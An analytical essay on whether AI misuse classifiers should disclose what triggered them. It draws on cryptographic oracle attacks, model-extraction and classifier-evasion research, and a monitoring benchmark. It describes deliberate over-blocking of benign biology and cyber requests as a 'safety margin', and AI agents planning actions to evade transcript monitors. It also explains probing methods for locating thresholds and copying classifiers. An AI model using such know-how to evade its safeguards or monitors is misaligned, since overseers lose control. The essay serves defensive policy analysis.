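# Should AI misuse classifiers tell users what triggered them? Evidence from bank secrecy rules, payment fraud and attacks on classifiers

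## What does a misuse classifier do, and what could its operator reveal?

A misuse classifier is an automated system that judges whether a request to an AI model, or the model's answer, falls in a forbidden or restricted area. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, run such classifiers alongside their models, mainly to keep people from getting help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Developers also train the model itself to decline dangerous requests, and the classifier is a separate backup for when that training fails.

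When a classifier acts, the company that runs it (the operator) has to decide how much to tell the user. A student with a biology question or a programmer fixing a bug would want to know what triggered it, and so would someone trying to get a weapon recipe past it. Banks, card companies and courts faced this problem long before AI companies did, and they have not all resolved it the same way.

### From text to score to flag

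Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company builds a classifier for Claude Fable 5, a model it launched in June 2026. Staff write a "constitution", a set of rules about what is restricted and allowed. They produce training examples from those rules and train a smaller AI system on the examples. A classifier of this sort gives each text a score, roughly an estimate of how likely the text is to be harmful, and acts when the score passes a threshold that the operator has set. The training and the threshold together determine the decision boundary, the line between inputs the classifier allows and inputs it flags. Nobody writes this boundary down, and even the operator can locate it only by testing.

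Most large systems work in stages to save money. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a probe that takes little compute screens all traffic by monitoring the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing text). Anything suspicious goes to a stronger classifier, which reads the request and the answer together, because an answer about "food flavorings" looks innocent without the request that set up the phrase as code for chemical reagents. A flag at the first stage only leads to a second check, so the first stage can flag generously. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a variant with a small classifier in place of the probe, and about a tenth of traffic went on to the second stage.

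OpenAI describes a similar arrangement in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September. A fast classifier picks out conversations that touch on biology or cybersecurity. A slower reasoning model then works out where the answer falls in a list of threats, and blocks it if the risk is high.

A classifier can also read an account's history. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that a message that seems harmless alone may belong to a worrying pattern across conversations. Judging a user's requests together over time is called stateful monitoring. It complicates explanations because the trigger, the feature that made the classifier act, may not be in the current request. OpenAI at one point told users of its GPT-5.6 models that a series of risky-looking requests could lead to extra checks on everything the account sent,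 whatever the subject. A question about train times could then be delayed because of earlier requests, and the user would find nothing wrong with the question itself.

### What follows a flag, and what the user notices

A refusal is obvious to the user because it replaces the answer or cuts it off halfway. Errors, warnings and bans are just as obvious. OpenAI tells developers who build on GPT-5 that an organisation that repeatedly reaches high risk thresholds will get an error and a warning email, and will lose access to the model if the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days. If OpenAI is highly confident that one of the developer's end users has committed a violation, it blocks that individual, and it says it cannot currently undo such a block. *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview by Clifford from the GPT-4 period, already listed warnings, reduced access and bans for users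 whose requests repeatedly triggered a filter.

A delay is harder to interpret. OpenAI may hold back an answer while a further check runs, and a user who sees only a slow response could think the server is busy.

In a fallback, the operator passes a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Users may not notice, because they still get an answer. When OpenAI's cyber checks began rerouting users of its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the product had no notices to tell them. OpenAI promised to add them in a message quoted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on its forum. By the end of April, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), the product displayed a notice and the logs named the substitute model. ChatGPT subscribers had a similar complaint about sensitive and emotional conversations. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* found it "not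 particularly clear" when the service switched models.

Two further measures are even harder for users to notice. For accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk, GPT-6 Astra withholds most of the dual-use cyber help (help that serves both attack and defence) that other users can get. These users see the refusals but have no ordinary account to compare them with. Users also don't learn of a report to the authorities unless someone mentions it. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others. Banks also file reports on their customers, and a bank that reveals one can commit an offence known as tipping off.

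### Why most flags can be wrong

A false positive is a harmless request that the classifier flags. A false negative is a harmful request that it misses. Even when both error rates are low, most of the people a classifier flags can be innocent. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. If its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and flags 0.5% of the harmless ones, it will flag 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones.

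- Harmful requests flagged: 100 × 0.95 = 95, with 5 missed.
- Harmless requests flagged: 999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000.
- Share of flags that are deserved: 95 ÷ 5,095 ≈ 1.9%.

Catching every harmful request would raise the share of correct flags only to 2%. That share depends mainly on how often the classifier flags harmless requests. If that rate fell to 0.05%, the classifier would wrongly flag about 500 requests, and still only 16% of its flags would be correct.

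The lower rate is realistic. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their test systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of live traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. The share of requests that are harmful is much less certain. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* relays a Wall Street Journal report that hundreds of users had made such requests since summer 2025 and that some got step-by-step guides. That is a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, but it includes only the people OpenAI noticed.

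The average false positive rate across a million users also understates how often some of them are wrongly flagged. Virologists, security researchers and programmers whose ordinary work resembles prohibited work are flagged repeatedly.

The operator chooses the balance between the two errors. Bursztein's *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks* (2018), which draws on his work on Gmail, points out that each further cut in one error rate raises the other by more. In his made-up figures, cutting one rate from 0.3% to 0.2% raises the other from 0.3% to 0.42%, and cutting it again to 0.1% raises the other to 2%. Gmail preferred to let some spam through, because losing a real email is worse. Anthropic made the opposite choice for Fable 5. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks even though it knows they are probably benign,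 so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions overall, including correct flags. They were strictest on biology, where they blocked almost every query at first. In August, a rewritten constitution and a retrained classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85%.

Anthropic defines a false positive as a flag on content outside the classifier's intended scope. A toxicologist's legitimate question about venom may be within that scope, because the rule covers dual-use work, so blocking it would not count as a false positive. A wider definition, any flag on harmless content, fits the question of disclosure better, because the toxicologist's harmless request is blocked either way. The remedy still depends on the cause. If the classifier made an error, the user needs a correction, but if the rule covers the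 request, the user needs to know that the rule exists and whether there is a trusted access programme, which loosens safeguards for users whose identity and purpose the operator has checked.

### Seven levels of disclosure

An operator can say nothing, explain fully, or reveal something in between. The invented examples below follow a toxicologist whose question triggered a classifier.

| What the operator reveals | What the toxicologist learns |
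|---|---|
| Nothing at all | An answer arrives, perhaps a weaker one, with no sign of a check |
| The fact that something was done | A safety check stopped or rerouted the request |
| The policy area | The check concerned biology |
| The written rule | The operator restricts help with producing or modifying toxins |
| The passage or behaviour that triggered the flag | The sentence on purification did it, or the dozen similar questions last week |
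| The score and threshold | The request scored 0.83 and the operator blocks at 0.80 |
| The classifier itself | A copy to run on as many drafts as the toxicologist likes |

OpenAI's help page *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes notices that belong near the top of the table. Users learn that a check is running or that the product can't show the content, and that a notice does not by itself mean they broke the rules. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, written for developers, describes a more specific response, which gives a policy area such as "cyber" or "bio" with a one-sentence explanation, or an empty value where no named category fits. Neither page mentions revealing the passage that triggered the classifier or the classifier's score.

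Part of the reason may be technical. Bursztein pointed out that a classifier outputs a decision, and explaining that decision takes additional information. He suggested comparing the blocked item with known attacks, inspecting the model's internal state, or training a separate classifier for each kind of abuse. With separate classifiers, the operator can identify the policy area with almost no extra work by checking which one fired. Identifying the passage that triggered it takes more work, and the explanation could be wrong.

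### A rule for everyone and a reason for one person

Unlike the other items in the table, the written rule is something an operator can publish without revealing anything about a particular request. In July 2026 Anthropic published a long list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers cover, divided into four categories. Ransomware and other malware are prohibited. Exploit development and penetration testing are high-risk dual use, which the company expects to block until it can better limit access to people it can trust. Scanning publicly accessible systems is low-risk dual use, which is often allowed but also often blocked as part of the safety margin. Debugging, log analysis and reverse engineering malware are benign, and the company says any blocks there are likely to be false positives.

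Such a list helps an innocent user even without an individual explanation. A programmer who can see that a debugging session has fallen back to a weaker model can check the list and conclude that this was probably a mistake. The list can't show which line of code triggered the fallback.

A published rule describes what the operator wants to block, whereas an explanation of one decision shows where the classifier actually drew the line in that case. False positives and false negatives are the cases where the classifier departs from what the operator wants. Explanations of individual decisions are more contentious than published rules because they help innocent users find false positives to complain about, but also help attackers find false negatives.

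### The conflict

On the arithmetic above, the great majority of flagged requests come from people who have done nothing wrong, and they can't contest an objection that nobody has explained to them. OpenAI's help page advises them to retry with a narrower request and, if a clearly benign request keeps failing, to send support the exact safety message, the time and a short description of the task. Guessing at the objection is risky, because repeated flags can lead to measures against the whole account, and an honest user who keeps rewording a question may look like someone probing (sending inputs to learn where the boundary lies). In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a virologist in Taiwan describes being refused answers, going round in circles with a help bot, and having no institutional account through which to apply for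 trusted access. The operator also escapes criticism for its mistakes if users can't see a safeguard, because they can't report that it misfires or object that the rule behind it is a bad one.

The case for saying little starts from the other 2%. A single success with a biological weapon could outweigh the harm from any number of wrongly blocked requests, and an attacker would see the same explanation as everyone else. If the operator names the passage on purification, it shows the attacker what to disguise as well as showing the toxicologist what to clarify. The operator can't give explanations only to innocent users, because if it could identify them from the text, it would not have flagged them. OpenAI showed outside testers of GPT-6 Astra which stage of the safeguards had blocked them, and reported that the testers could probe weak points "far more systematically" than ordinary access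 would allow. The four private firms involved still found no jailbreak (a way of prompting a model past its safeguards) that met the company's severity criteria. OpenAI's internal testers, who could also see the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, did find new ones.

If Anthropic is right, an operator that tells users about a safeguard may have to block more harmless requests to get the same protection. In June 2026, after an outcry over a Fable 5 safeguard that worked without telling users, the company wrote that visible safeguards can be probed and so have to be robust, whereas invisible ones can be targeted more narrowly, with very few false positives (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*). Anthropic still made the safeguard visible, and called hiding it "the wrong tradeoff".

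## What does each answer from a classifier teach someone who is probing it?

Anthropic has written that people can probe a visible safeguard, a familiar problem in computer security. A query oracle is any system that answers chosen questions and so lets the asker learn a secret piece by piece. One answer may reveal almost nothing, but the asker can use earlier answers to choose each new question, and can learn more as long as the system keeps answering. Cryptographers have studied such oracles since the 1990s and have already tried the obvious remedy of no longer giving reasons.

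### Error messages that revealed secrets

In the 1990s, a browser opening a secure connection encrypted a secret value with the website's public key and sent it to the server. Before encrypting the value, the browser added padding (a fixed beginning and some random filler) to bring the message up to the right length. The server decrypted the message, checked the padding and returned an error if it was wrong. *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* (Bleichenbacher, 1998) showed that an attacker could use such replies to undo the encryption, even if they revealed only whether a message was well formed.

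The attack works because RSA encryption lets anyone turn the encrypted form of a number m into the encrypted form of m × s, for any multiplier s, without learning m. (The product wraps round at a large public number, as hours wrap round at twelve.) Correctly padded messages all begin with the same two bytes, so the numbers they represent all fall in one narrow range. An attacker who has recorded someone else's encrypted message sends the server altered copies of it, each with a different multiplier. Most produce an error. Whenever one doesn't, the attacker learns that m × s lies in the narrow range after wrapping, and can rule out every value of m for which that would be false, until only one is left.

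Bleichenbacher estimated that his attack would take about a million queries. In *Return Of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat (ROBOT)* (2018), Böck, Somorovsky and Young report that an improved version needs about 10,000 queries on average against the most revealing servers and about 18 million against the least revealing. The least revealing servers also reject messages for other faults, and the attacker can't tell which fault caused a rejection.

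Vaudenay's *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (2002) showed the same weakness in another type of encryption, in which both sides share a key and encrypt text block by block. The receiver again has to check the format after decrypting, and usually replies with an acknowledgment or an error message, from which an attacker can learn whether the format was valid.

The designers of TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, responded to Bleichenbacher's attack by making the server's replies uniform. If a message was badly padded, the server was to replace the secret with a random value and continue. The attacker knew neither the secret nor the random value, so the connection would fail later with the same alert whether or not the padding was correct.

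Nineteen years after the original attack, Böck, Somorovsky and Young scanned popular websites to see whether this had worked. *The ROBOT Attack*, a website that accompanies their paper, reports that 27 of the 100 most popular domains were vulnerable, including Facebook and PayPal. The researchers demonstrated this by signing a message with Facebook's private key. Many of the servers leaked information through something other than the wording of an alert. Some reset the connection after one kind of message and let it time out after another, and some sent the same alert twice. A product made by the company F5 dropped the connection at once if the padding was wrong and otherwise waited for the next message. The scan did not measure response times, which other researchers had already used as an oracle. Böck and colleagues called the official countermeasures "incredibly complex" and advised operators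 to switch off this kind of encryption.

Someone probing a classifier can still learn from its answers when the reasons are withheld, as long as the outcome is visible. Withholding the reasons can still help a defender by making the probing much slower, as the gap between 10,000 and 18 million queries shows.

A misuse classifier can't withhold information from a prober as easily as a TLS server can. An ordinary browser doesn't send badly padded messages, so a server can respond to all of them in the same way without affecting honest users. A misuse classifier does flag honest users, and its decision is visible because the user either gets help or doesn't. A pause while a second check runs can also indicate that the first stage flagged the request, even if the user then gets a full answer. A silent fallback to a weaker model comes closest to hiding the outcome, but only from people who can't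 tell its answers from the stronger model's.

### Ten answers locate a threshold

Suppose a classifier measures only one thing. It scores every request from 0 to 1 and flags any score above a secret threshold, here 0.63. Someone probing it can send a request with any score they choose. The classifier allows their first request, at 0.5, so they know the threshold is at least 0.5. It then flags a request at 0.75, allows one at 0.625 and flags one at 0.6875. Each answer halves the range in which the threshold could lie, so after four answers they have narrowed it to between 0.625 and 0.6875, a sixteenth of the scale.

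Each answer halves the remaining range, so n answers narrow it to 1/2ⁿ of the scale. Ten answers narrow it to about a thousandth of the scale, and twenty to about a millionth. Someone who instead tested the scale in steps of a thousandth, without using earlier answers to choose the next point, could need about a thousand requests to get the same precision as those ten answers.

Real requests can vary in thousands of ways at once, not just along a line, and users can change the numbers that the classifier computes only by changing their words. Finding the boundary is also not enough for an attacker, who needs a request that the classifier allows and that still produces the dangerous answer. A question about nerve agents will pass if its author rewords it until it is about baking, but the answer will then no longer be about nerve agents.

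### Getting past a classifier without learning all of it

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, built this requirement into a formal definition. They had spam in mind. A classifier c takes an input x, described by n features, and outputs 1 if it flags the input and 0 if it allows it. The adversary may ask for c(x) at any x, and starts with one flagged example and one allowed example. A cost function a(x) measures how far x falls short of what the adversary would ideally send. For a spammer, the ideal is the most persuasive sales pitch, and every changed word weakens it. The adversary's problem is then:

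- find the x with the smallest a(x) among all inputs for which c(x) = 0.

Lowd and Meek call a class of classifiers learnable in this sense if an adversary can always solve the problem with a number of queries that grows polynomially (for instance, as n² or n³) rather than exponentially (as 2ⁿ). The class is k-learnable if the same is true of finding an input that costs at most k times the minimum. The adversary needs only one low-cost input that the classifier lets through, so it doesn't have to map the whole boundary.

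Their main results concern linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and flag the input if the total exceeds a threshold T (in symbols, w · x > T). Many spam filters of the time worked like this. If the features can take any numerical value, the adversary can get as close to the minimum cost as desired. In the proof, the adversary starts from the flagged example and changes its features one at a time to match the allowed one. The label flips after at most n queries, and the last feature changed must affect the classification. The adversary then locates the boundary along that feature by repeated halving, as on the one-dimensional scale. Similar searches along the other features give their relative weights, which show the adversary which single feature changes the total most relative to its cost.

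Features that are either present or absent, such as words in an email, make the problem harder. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the outcome is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. But if all changes count equally, an adversary who is still ignorant of much of the classifier can find an allowed input using at most twice the minimum number of changes.

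For some classifiers, an adversary can't efficiently find a way past by sending queries. Lowd and Meek describe one that allows exactly two inputs. An adversary who knows the first can find the second only by luck or exhaustive search. But such a filter would be useless to ordinary people, and an AI company must allow an enormous variety of requests to serve them.

To test the theory in practice, Lowd and Meek trained two kinds of spam filter on 500,000 Hotmail messages and simulated a spammer who could send test messages to an account and see only which ones arrived. When the spammer chose from the 1,000 most common English words in the data, the median successful run took about 25,000 queries against the first filter and 10,000 against the second. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the medians rose to 261,000 and 119,000. More than half of the disguised messages used at most 17% more word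 changes than the minimum, and none used more than 50% more. In 16% of the runs against the first filter and 28% against the second, the search could not start because the spammer found no single change that flipped the label.

These results are more than twenty years old, and the filters were far simpler than a language model that reads a whole conversation, so the theorems don't apply to such a model. But searches against deployed AI safeguards have also succeeded with block-or-allow answers alone, and criminals who guess card numbers rely on little more than "accepted" or "declined". The number of queries still matters a great deal, because an operator can notice, limit or charge for a flood of them.

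### Why scores reveal more than decisions

A classifier can output the score behind its decision as well as the decision itself. In 2016 the machine-learning services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft all did this by default. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed how much these scores revealed.

Their simplest case is a logistic model, which adds up weighted features as a linear classifier does and then squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

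- score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + β))

Here w holds one weight for each of the d features, and β is a constant. Anyone who sees the exact score can calculate w · x + β, because it equals ln(score / (1 − score)). Each query therefore gives one linear equation in the model's d + 1 unknown numbers, and d + 1 suitable queries are enough to solve for all of them.

In a toy model with two features, the secret numbers are the weights, 2 and 1, and a constant, −3. A query with both features at 0 returns a score of 0.047, which converts to log-odds of −3, so the constant is −3. A query with only the first feature at 1 returns 0.269, or log-odds of −1, so the first feature adds 2. A query with only the second feature at 1 returns 0.119, or log-odds of −2, so the second feature adds 1. The user now has the entire model after three queries, and if the operator also discloses that it blocks at 0.80, the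 user can work out exactly which future requests would be blocked without querying the classifier again.

Tramèr and colleagues ran the attack on logistic models trained on public datasets. The attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. They then tried again using only the labels, without the scores. They used Lowd and Meek's method for the two-class models and trained a local copy on the answers for the others. The query counts below are averages.

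| Model under attack | With exact scores | With labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Two-class logistic model | 41 (perfect copy) | About 2,050 |
| Logistic model with several classes | 260 (perfect copy) | 26,000 (over 99.9% agreement) |
| Small neural network | 5,410 (over 99.9% agreement) | 108,200 (98–99% agreement) |

Hiding the scores meant that copying a model took 20 to 100 times as many queries, but it didn't prevent copying. An attacker who would accept a slightly worse copy needed fewer queries. For the two-class models, 827 label-only queries on average produced a copy that agreed with the original more than 99% of the time.

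An operator could compromise by rounding the scores. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places made no difference to the attack on logistic models with several classes. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still did far better than one that used only labels.

The exact numbers apply to the small models of 2016, and no one can solve a modern language-model classifier with 41 equations. But scores still help someone probing a classifier more than bare decisions do. When a message is far over the threshold for flagging, small changes don't alter the decision, so the user learns nothing from most queries. A score changes with every edit and shows whether the edit helped. That is a good reason to leave scores out of notices to users, and the notices that OpenAI and Anthropic describe don't include them.

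Since then, research on copying models through their answers has turned to large language models, where the valuable secret is the model's reasoning and companies show users a summary of it. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that these summaries help a copyist about as much as the full reasoning does. A model's reasoning is a different secret from a classifier's decision boundary, but the finding is evidence that an abridged disclosure can help an adversary nearly as much as a complete one.

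### How much can one answer reveal?

An answer that can take k different forms gives the user at most log₂(k) bits of information, where one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. A decision to allow or block, with no explanation, therefore gives at most one bit. If the operator adds the policy area, so that the possible answers are "allowed", "biology", "cyber" and "other", the maximum rises to two bits.

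The ceilings below apply to the levels of disclosure in the toxicologist's example, with some invented details to make them countable.

| What the user can see | Most that one answer can leak |
|---|---|
| No difference of any kind between outcomes | 0 bits |
| Allowed or flagged | 1 bit |
| Allowed, or flagged under one of three policy areas | 2 bits |
| Allowed, or which one of 15 sentences triggered the flag | 4 bits |
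| A score rounded to two decimal places | 6.7 bits |
| A similar request that would have passed | A point near the boundary, with its label |
| The classifier itself | Everything, with no further need to ask |

The table leaves out the published rule because it isn't an answer to a specific request, but an attacker can learn from the rule roughly where to start.

A classifier's answer gives the most information only if every possible answer is equally likely. If a classifier flags 0.5% of ordinary requests, seeing its decision on a random one gives the user about 0.045 bits on average, because the user could almost always have guessed it. People probing the classifier get close to a full bit each time by choosing requests whose outcome they can't predict. A decision can therefore give them about twenty times as much information as it gives an ordinary user.

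How much a user learns from an answer also depends on what they already know, which favours telling users which policy area triggered the flag. Someone who has been trying to get help with a toxin learns very little from being told that the flag concerned biology. The same notice tells a programmer whose code contains the word "virus" a lot, because it points to a misunderstanding they would never have guessed. The operator gives away more if it runs several classifiers on the same subject and reveals which of them fired, because an attacker could then work on them one at a time.

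Naming the passage that triggered the classifier is less one-sided. An attacker usually already knows which sentence is dangerous, but if the classifier missed it and flagged something else, the attacker learns where the classifier is weak.

The number of further queries an answer saves the attacker is a better way to rank disclosures than the number of bits it carries. Counting bits measures how much information an answer could contain about anything, including information that is no use for evasion. In experiments by Tramèr and colleagues, a score rounded to two decimal places could carry at most seven times as much information as a two-way decision, yet exact scores cut the number of queries by a factor of 50 or 100.

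### "It would have passed if..."

By that test, counterfactual explanations are especially informative. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have produced a different outcome. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it would have granted the loan if their income had been £3,000 higher. Such explanations appeal to people who design systems for recourse because the applicant learns what to do next.

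On the one-dimensional scale with its threshold at 0.63, a user whose request scores 0.9 might learn from a counterfactual explanation that anything up to 0.63 would have passed. That one reply reveals the threshold, which the halving procedure only approximates after ten replies. With many features, a counterfactual gives only one point close to the boundary, so the user still has to ask again to find the boundary's shape elsewhere.

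*Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) measured how much counterfactuals help someone copy a model. The researchers trained small neural networks on three public datasets, one for each prediction task: whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, whether an offender will reoffend, and whether a credit card holder will default. A simulated attacker submitted descriptions of people and received a prediction and one counterfactual for each. Every query therefore gave the attacker two labelled examples for training a copy: the original description, and a counterfactual on the other side of the boundary and close to it.

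With 250 queries, the copies agreed with the originals about 90% of the time or more on all three datasets. With 1,000 queries, agreement reached roughly 94%, 93% and 98%. For comparison, Aïvodji and colleagues trained copies on predictions alone, using 8,059 queries for the income data, 1,192 for reoffending and 4,948 for credit. Those copies did worse in every case, agreeing with the originals between 71% and 89% of the time.

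The comparison probably overstates how much explanations help an attacker, because a cleverer attacker without them might have closed part of the gap. The label-only attacker submitted records from the dataset as they came, without searching near the decision boundary, although Tramèr and colleagues had already found that such searching works better on simpler models. The label-only copies were also poor, with accuracy of 76% on the income data and 78% on the credit data, which is about what anyone would get by predicting the more common outcome for every person.

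The attack was also weaker when the attacker knew nothing about the people the model was trained on and had to make up random combinations of features, many of them unrealistic. On the income data, agreement then fell to between 84% and 86%, even with 1,000 queries. Offering several counterfactuals per query, as some systems do to give applicants a choice, made the copies better. *DualCF* (2022) later aimed to make copying from the same kind of explanation more efficient.

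These models used between 8 and 23 attributes, so 250 queries should not be taken as an estimate for a classifier that reads free text. The definition of a counterfactual explanation is more relevant to misuse classifiers. A counterfactual explanation is the input nearest to the original that the classifier would treat differently. When the original is a flagged request, finding that input is the same problem Lowd and Meek describe, which is to find the allowed input that departs least from what the adversary wanted to send. An operator that offers counterfactuals would be solving that problem for the attacker.

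How bad that is depends on where the classifier's boundary lies. If the suggested change removes the danger ("this would have passed without the request for quantities"), the attacker gets a harmless answer and the toxicologist still gets a useful one. If the change gets the request past the classifier but leaves the danger in place, the explanation has revealed a false negative. An operator would have to check which kind of change it was suggesting, and it can't use the classifier that made the decision to do so.

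### What happened when an AI adversary received explanations

Most of this evidence concerns people copying small models. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi tested disclosure more directly in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (October 2026). They gave an AI adversary the reasons for a flag and let it try again.

Their benchmark tests monitors, which are AI systems that read the transcript of an AI agent's work and rate how suspicious it looks from 1 to 10. It contains about 6,200 transcripts of two main kinds. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful task into steps that each look innocent on their own. In an injection attack, the harmful instruction is in material the agent reads during its task, such as an email.

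The feedback experiment used the first 40 harmful transcripts of each type that a monitor had caught. The open-weight model Gemma 4 26B acted as the adversary, rewriting each transcript to try to get it past the same monitor. It had up to five attempts, and before each one it received feedback on where the monitor had flagged the previous version and why. On the scale of disclosure, this feedback is the triggering passage plus a stated reason.

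The adversary could change some of the wording in a transcript but not the agent's recorded actions. In the decomposition transcripts, it could rewrite the agent's commentary on its own work. In the injection transcripts, it could also rewrite the text that carried the harmful instruction. An attempt counted as a success only if the harm was still there after the rewrite and the monitor failed to flag the transcript in at least two of three runs.

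A monitor that judged the overall intention of the conversation missed 5 of the 40 injection transcripts and 2 of the 40 decomposition transcripts. A second monitor, which judged the agent's current action in the same transcripts, missed 2 injection transcripts and no decomposition transcripts at the same threshold. When the researchers set its threshold to flag about a tenth of harmless transcripts, it missed no injection transcripts and 1 decomposition transcript. Attempts after the second added no successes in any version. Pramod and colleagues observe that the adversary's rewrites rarely removed the harm, but it couldn't find wording that concealed the harm.

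These figures are only weak evidence that a monitor can explain its decisions several times without becoming much less effective. The experiment had no comparison run without feedback, and the adversary had the monitor's reasons even on its first attempt, so the results can't show how many of the successes, if any, came from the explanations. The sample is also small, so 5 out of 40 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 27%.

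The monitor with the most failures was hardly better than chance at distinguishing harmful injection transcripts from harmless ones, and it gave the maximum suspicion score to 63% of the harmless ones. A monitor that rates so many harmless transcripts as highly suspicious is hard to evade, whatever the adversary is told. The action-judging monitor was also hard to evade on injections, because its adjusted threshold was 1.2 on a scale that starts at 1, so a transcript needed a score close to the minimum to pass.

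The largest limit is that the actions in the transcripts could not change. A real attacker who learned that a certain step had revealed the plan could choose a different step and see what the agent did next. The adversary in this study could only describe the same step in other words, which is little help against a monitor that looks at actions. Pramod and colleagues contrast their result with SLEIGHT-Bench, a set of 40 attacks in which the agent is the adversary and plans its actions to avoid detection. A monitor running on Claude Opus 4.6, at a false positive rate of 1%, failed to catch 20 of them in any of ten trials. Pramod and colleagues don't know where between these two results a live attacker who received explanations would fall, and recorded transcripts can't settle it.

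## Can probing be made costly without hiding the decisions?

An operator that shows users its decisions can still make those decisions expensive to collect. Most research on attacks counts queries as though they all cost the same. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argued that this is wrong for security systems, where an allowed query costs the sender almost nothing and a flagged one can cost them the account. They wrote the attacker's cost as:

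- cost = all queries × base cost + flagged queries × cost of a flag

The base cost covers fees, bandwidth and waiting time. The cost of a flag covers suspensions, blocked internet addresses and opening another account.

Attacks designed to save queries did badly by this measure. When Debenedetti and colleagues ran five of them against an image classifier, it flagged between 50% and 84% of the queries. They then redesigned several attacks to trigger fewer flags, usually by sending more queries in total. Against a commercial detector of sexual images, one attack originally needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged. The redesigned version needed 311 queries, but only 79 were flagged. Under a rule like Meta's, which restricts an account for a day after seven violations, the attacker would use 12 accounts instead of 25. Debenedetti and colleagues suggested rating a defence by the number of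 flags an attacker triggers before succeeding.

Operators can also make probing harder by limiting how many queries an account can send, because the limit counts allowed queries as well as flagged ones. In *Rewriting the Budget*, Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) used the example of X, which allows 2,400 posts a day, and assumed that it suspends an account after ten violations. Some attacks that try to avoid flags send about a million allowed queries for every 100 flagged ones. Suspensions alone would use up 10 accounts, but an attacker who opened a new account at each daily limit instead of waiting would need about 400.

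These experiments altered image pixels, so the counts are weak evidence about a classifier that reads text. The asymmetry applies to any operator that bans accounts.

### What changes the attacker's bill

Suppose an attacker needs 10,000 probes to get past a misuse classifier, which flags half of them. The operator bans an account after 20 flags, and a new account costs $20. The attacker triggers 5,000 flags, uses up 250 accounts and pays $5,000, or $1 per flag. All the numbers are invented, and the table changes one assumption at a time.

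| Change | Accounts used | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | $5,000 |
| Identity checks raise the price of an account to $200 | 250 | $50,000 |
| The operator bans after 5 flags instead of 20 | 1,000 | $20,000 |
| Every request costs 10 cents | 250 | $6,000 |
| The attacker probes more cautiously, with 30,000 probes and a flag on 5% of them | 75 | $1,500 |
| Explanations cut the number of probes needed to 1,000 | 25 | $500 |

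Identity checks hinder probing the most, and they also best concentrate the burden on attackers, because an honest user goes through the check once and this attacker has to get past it 250 times. If the operator bans the person and not just the account, the attacker needs 250 identities, whatever an account costs. But identity checks also take some privacy from honest users and shut out people who lack the right documents or institutional affiliation.

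A lower ban threshold gets honest users banned sooner. A virologist who sends 50 requests a day and has 2% of them flagged by mistake averages one flag a day. She would be banned after about 20 working days if the threshold were 20 flags, but after about five if it were 5. If the operator explained its flags, she could reword her requests and be flagged less often.

A price per request hardly burdens attackers more than legitimate customers. An extra charge of 10 cents per request adds up to $1,000 for 10,000 requests, whether they come from an attacker or from a company sending harmless ones.

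In the last row, explanations that save the attacker nine probes out of ten also cut the attacker's cost by nine tenths. Combining the explanations with the $200 identity check would bring the cost back to $5,000. An operator can therefore offset the effect of some disclosure by making accounts harder to replace, as long as it knows roughly how many probes the disclosure saves. There is little public evidence on that number for real misuse classifiers.

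A bill of $5,000 would put off a curious teenager but not a government or a well-funded criminal group. The model also applies only if the attacker has to practise on the real system. Someone who prepares an attack elsewhere and submits only the finished version pays almost nothing, and query monitoring will not reveal the preparation.

### Detecting probes by their similarity

Counting flags ignores whatever the allowed queries might reveal. Stateful monitoring uses both. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, started from the observation that someone searching for a classifier's boundary sends long runs of nearly identical queries. Their detector, built for images, works as follows:

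1. It stores a user's recent queries, each converted into a short list of numbers so that images that look alike get similar lists.
2. When a new query arrives, it finds the 50 most similar ones in that user's history.
3. It calculates the average distance between the new query and those 50.
4. If the average is below a threshold, it reports an attack and the operator cancels the account.

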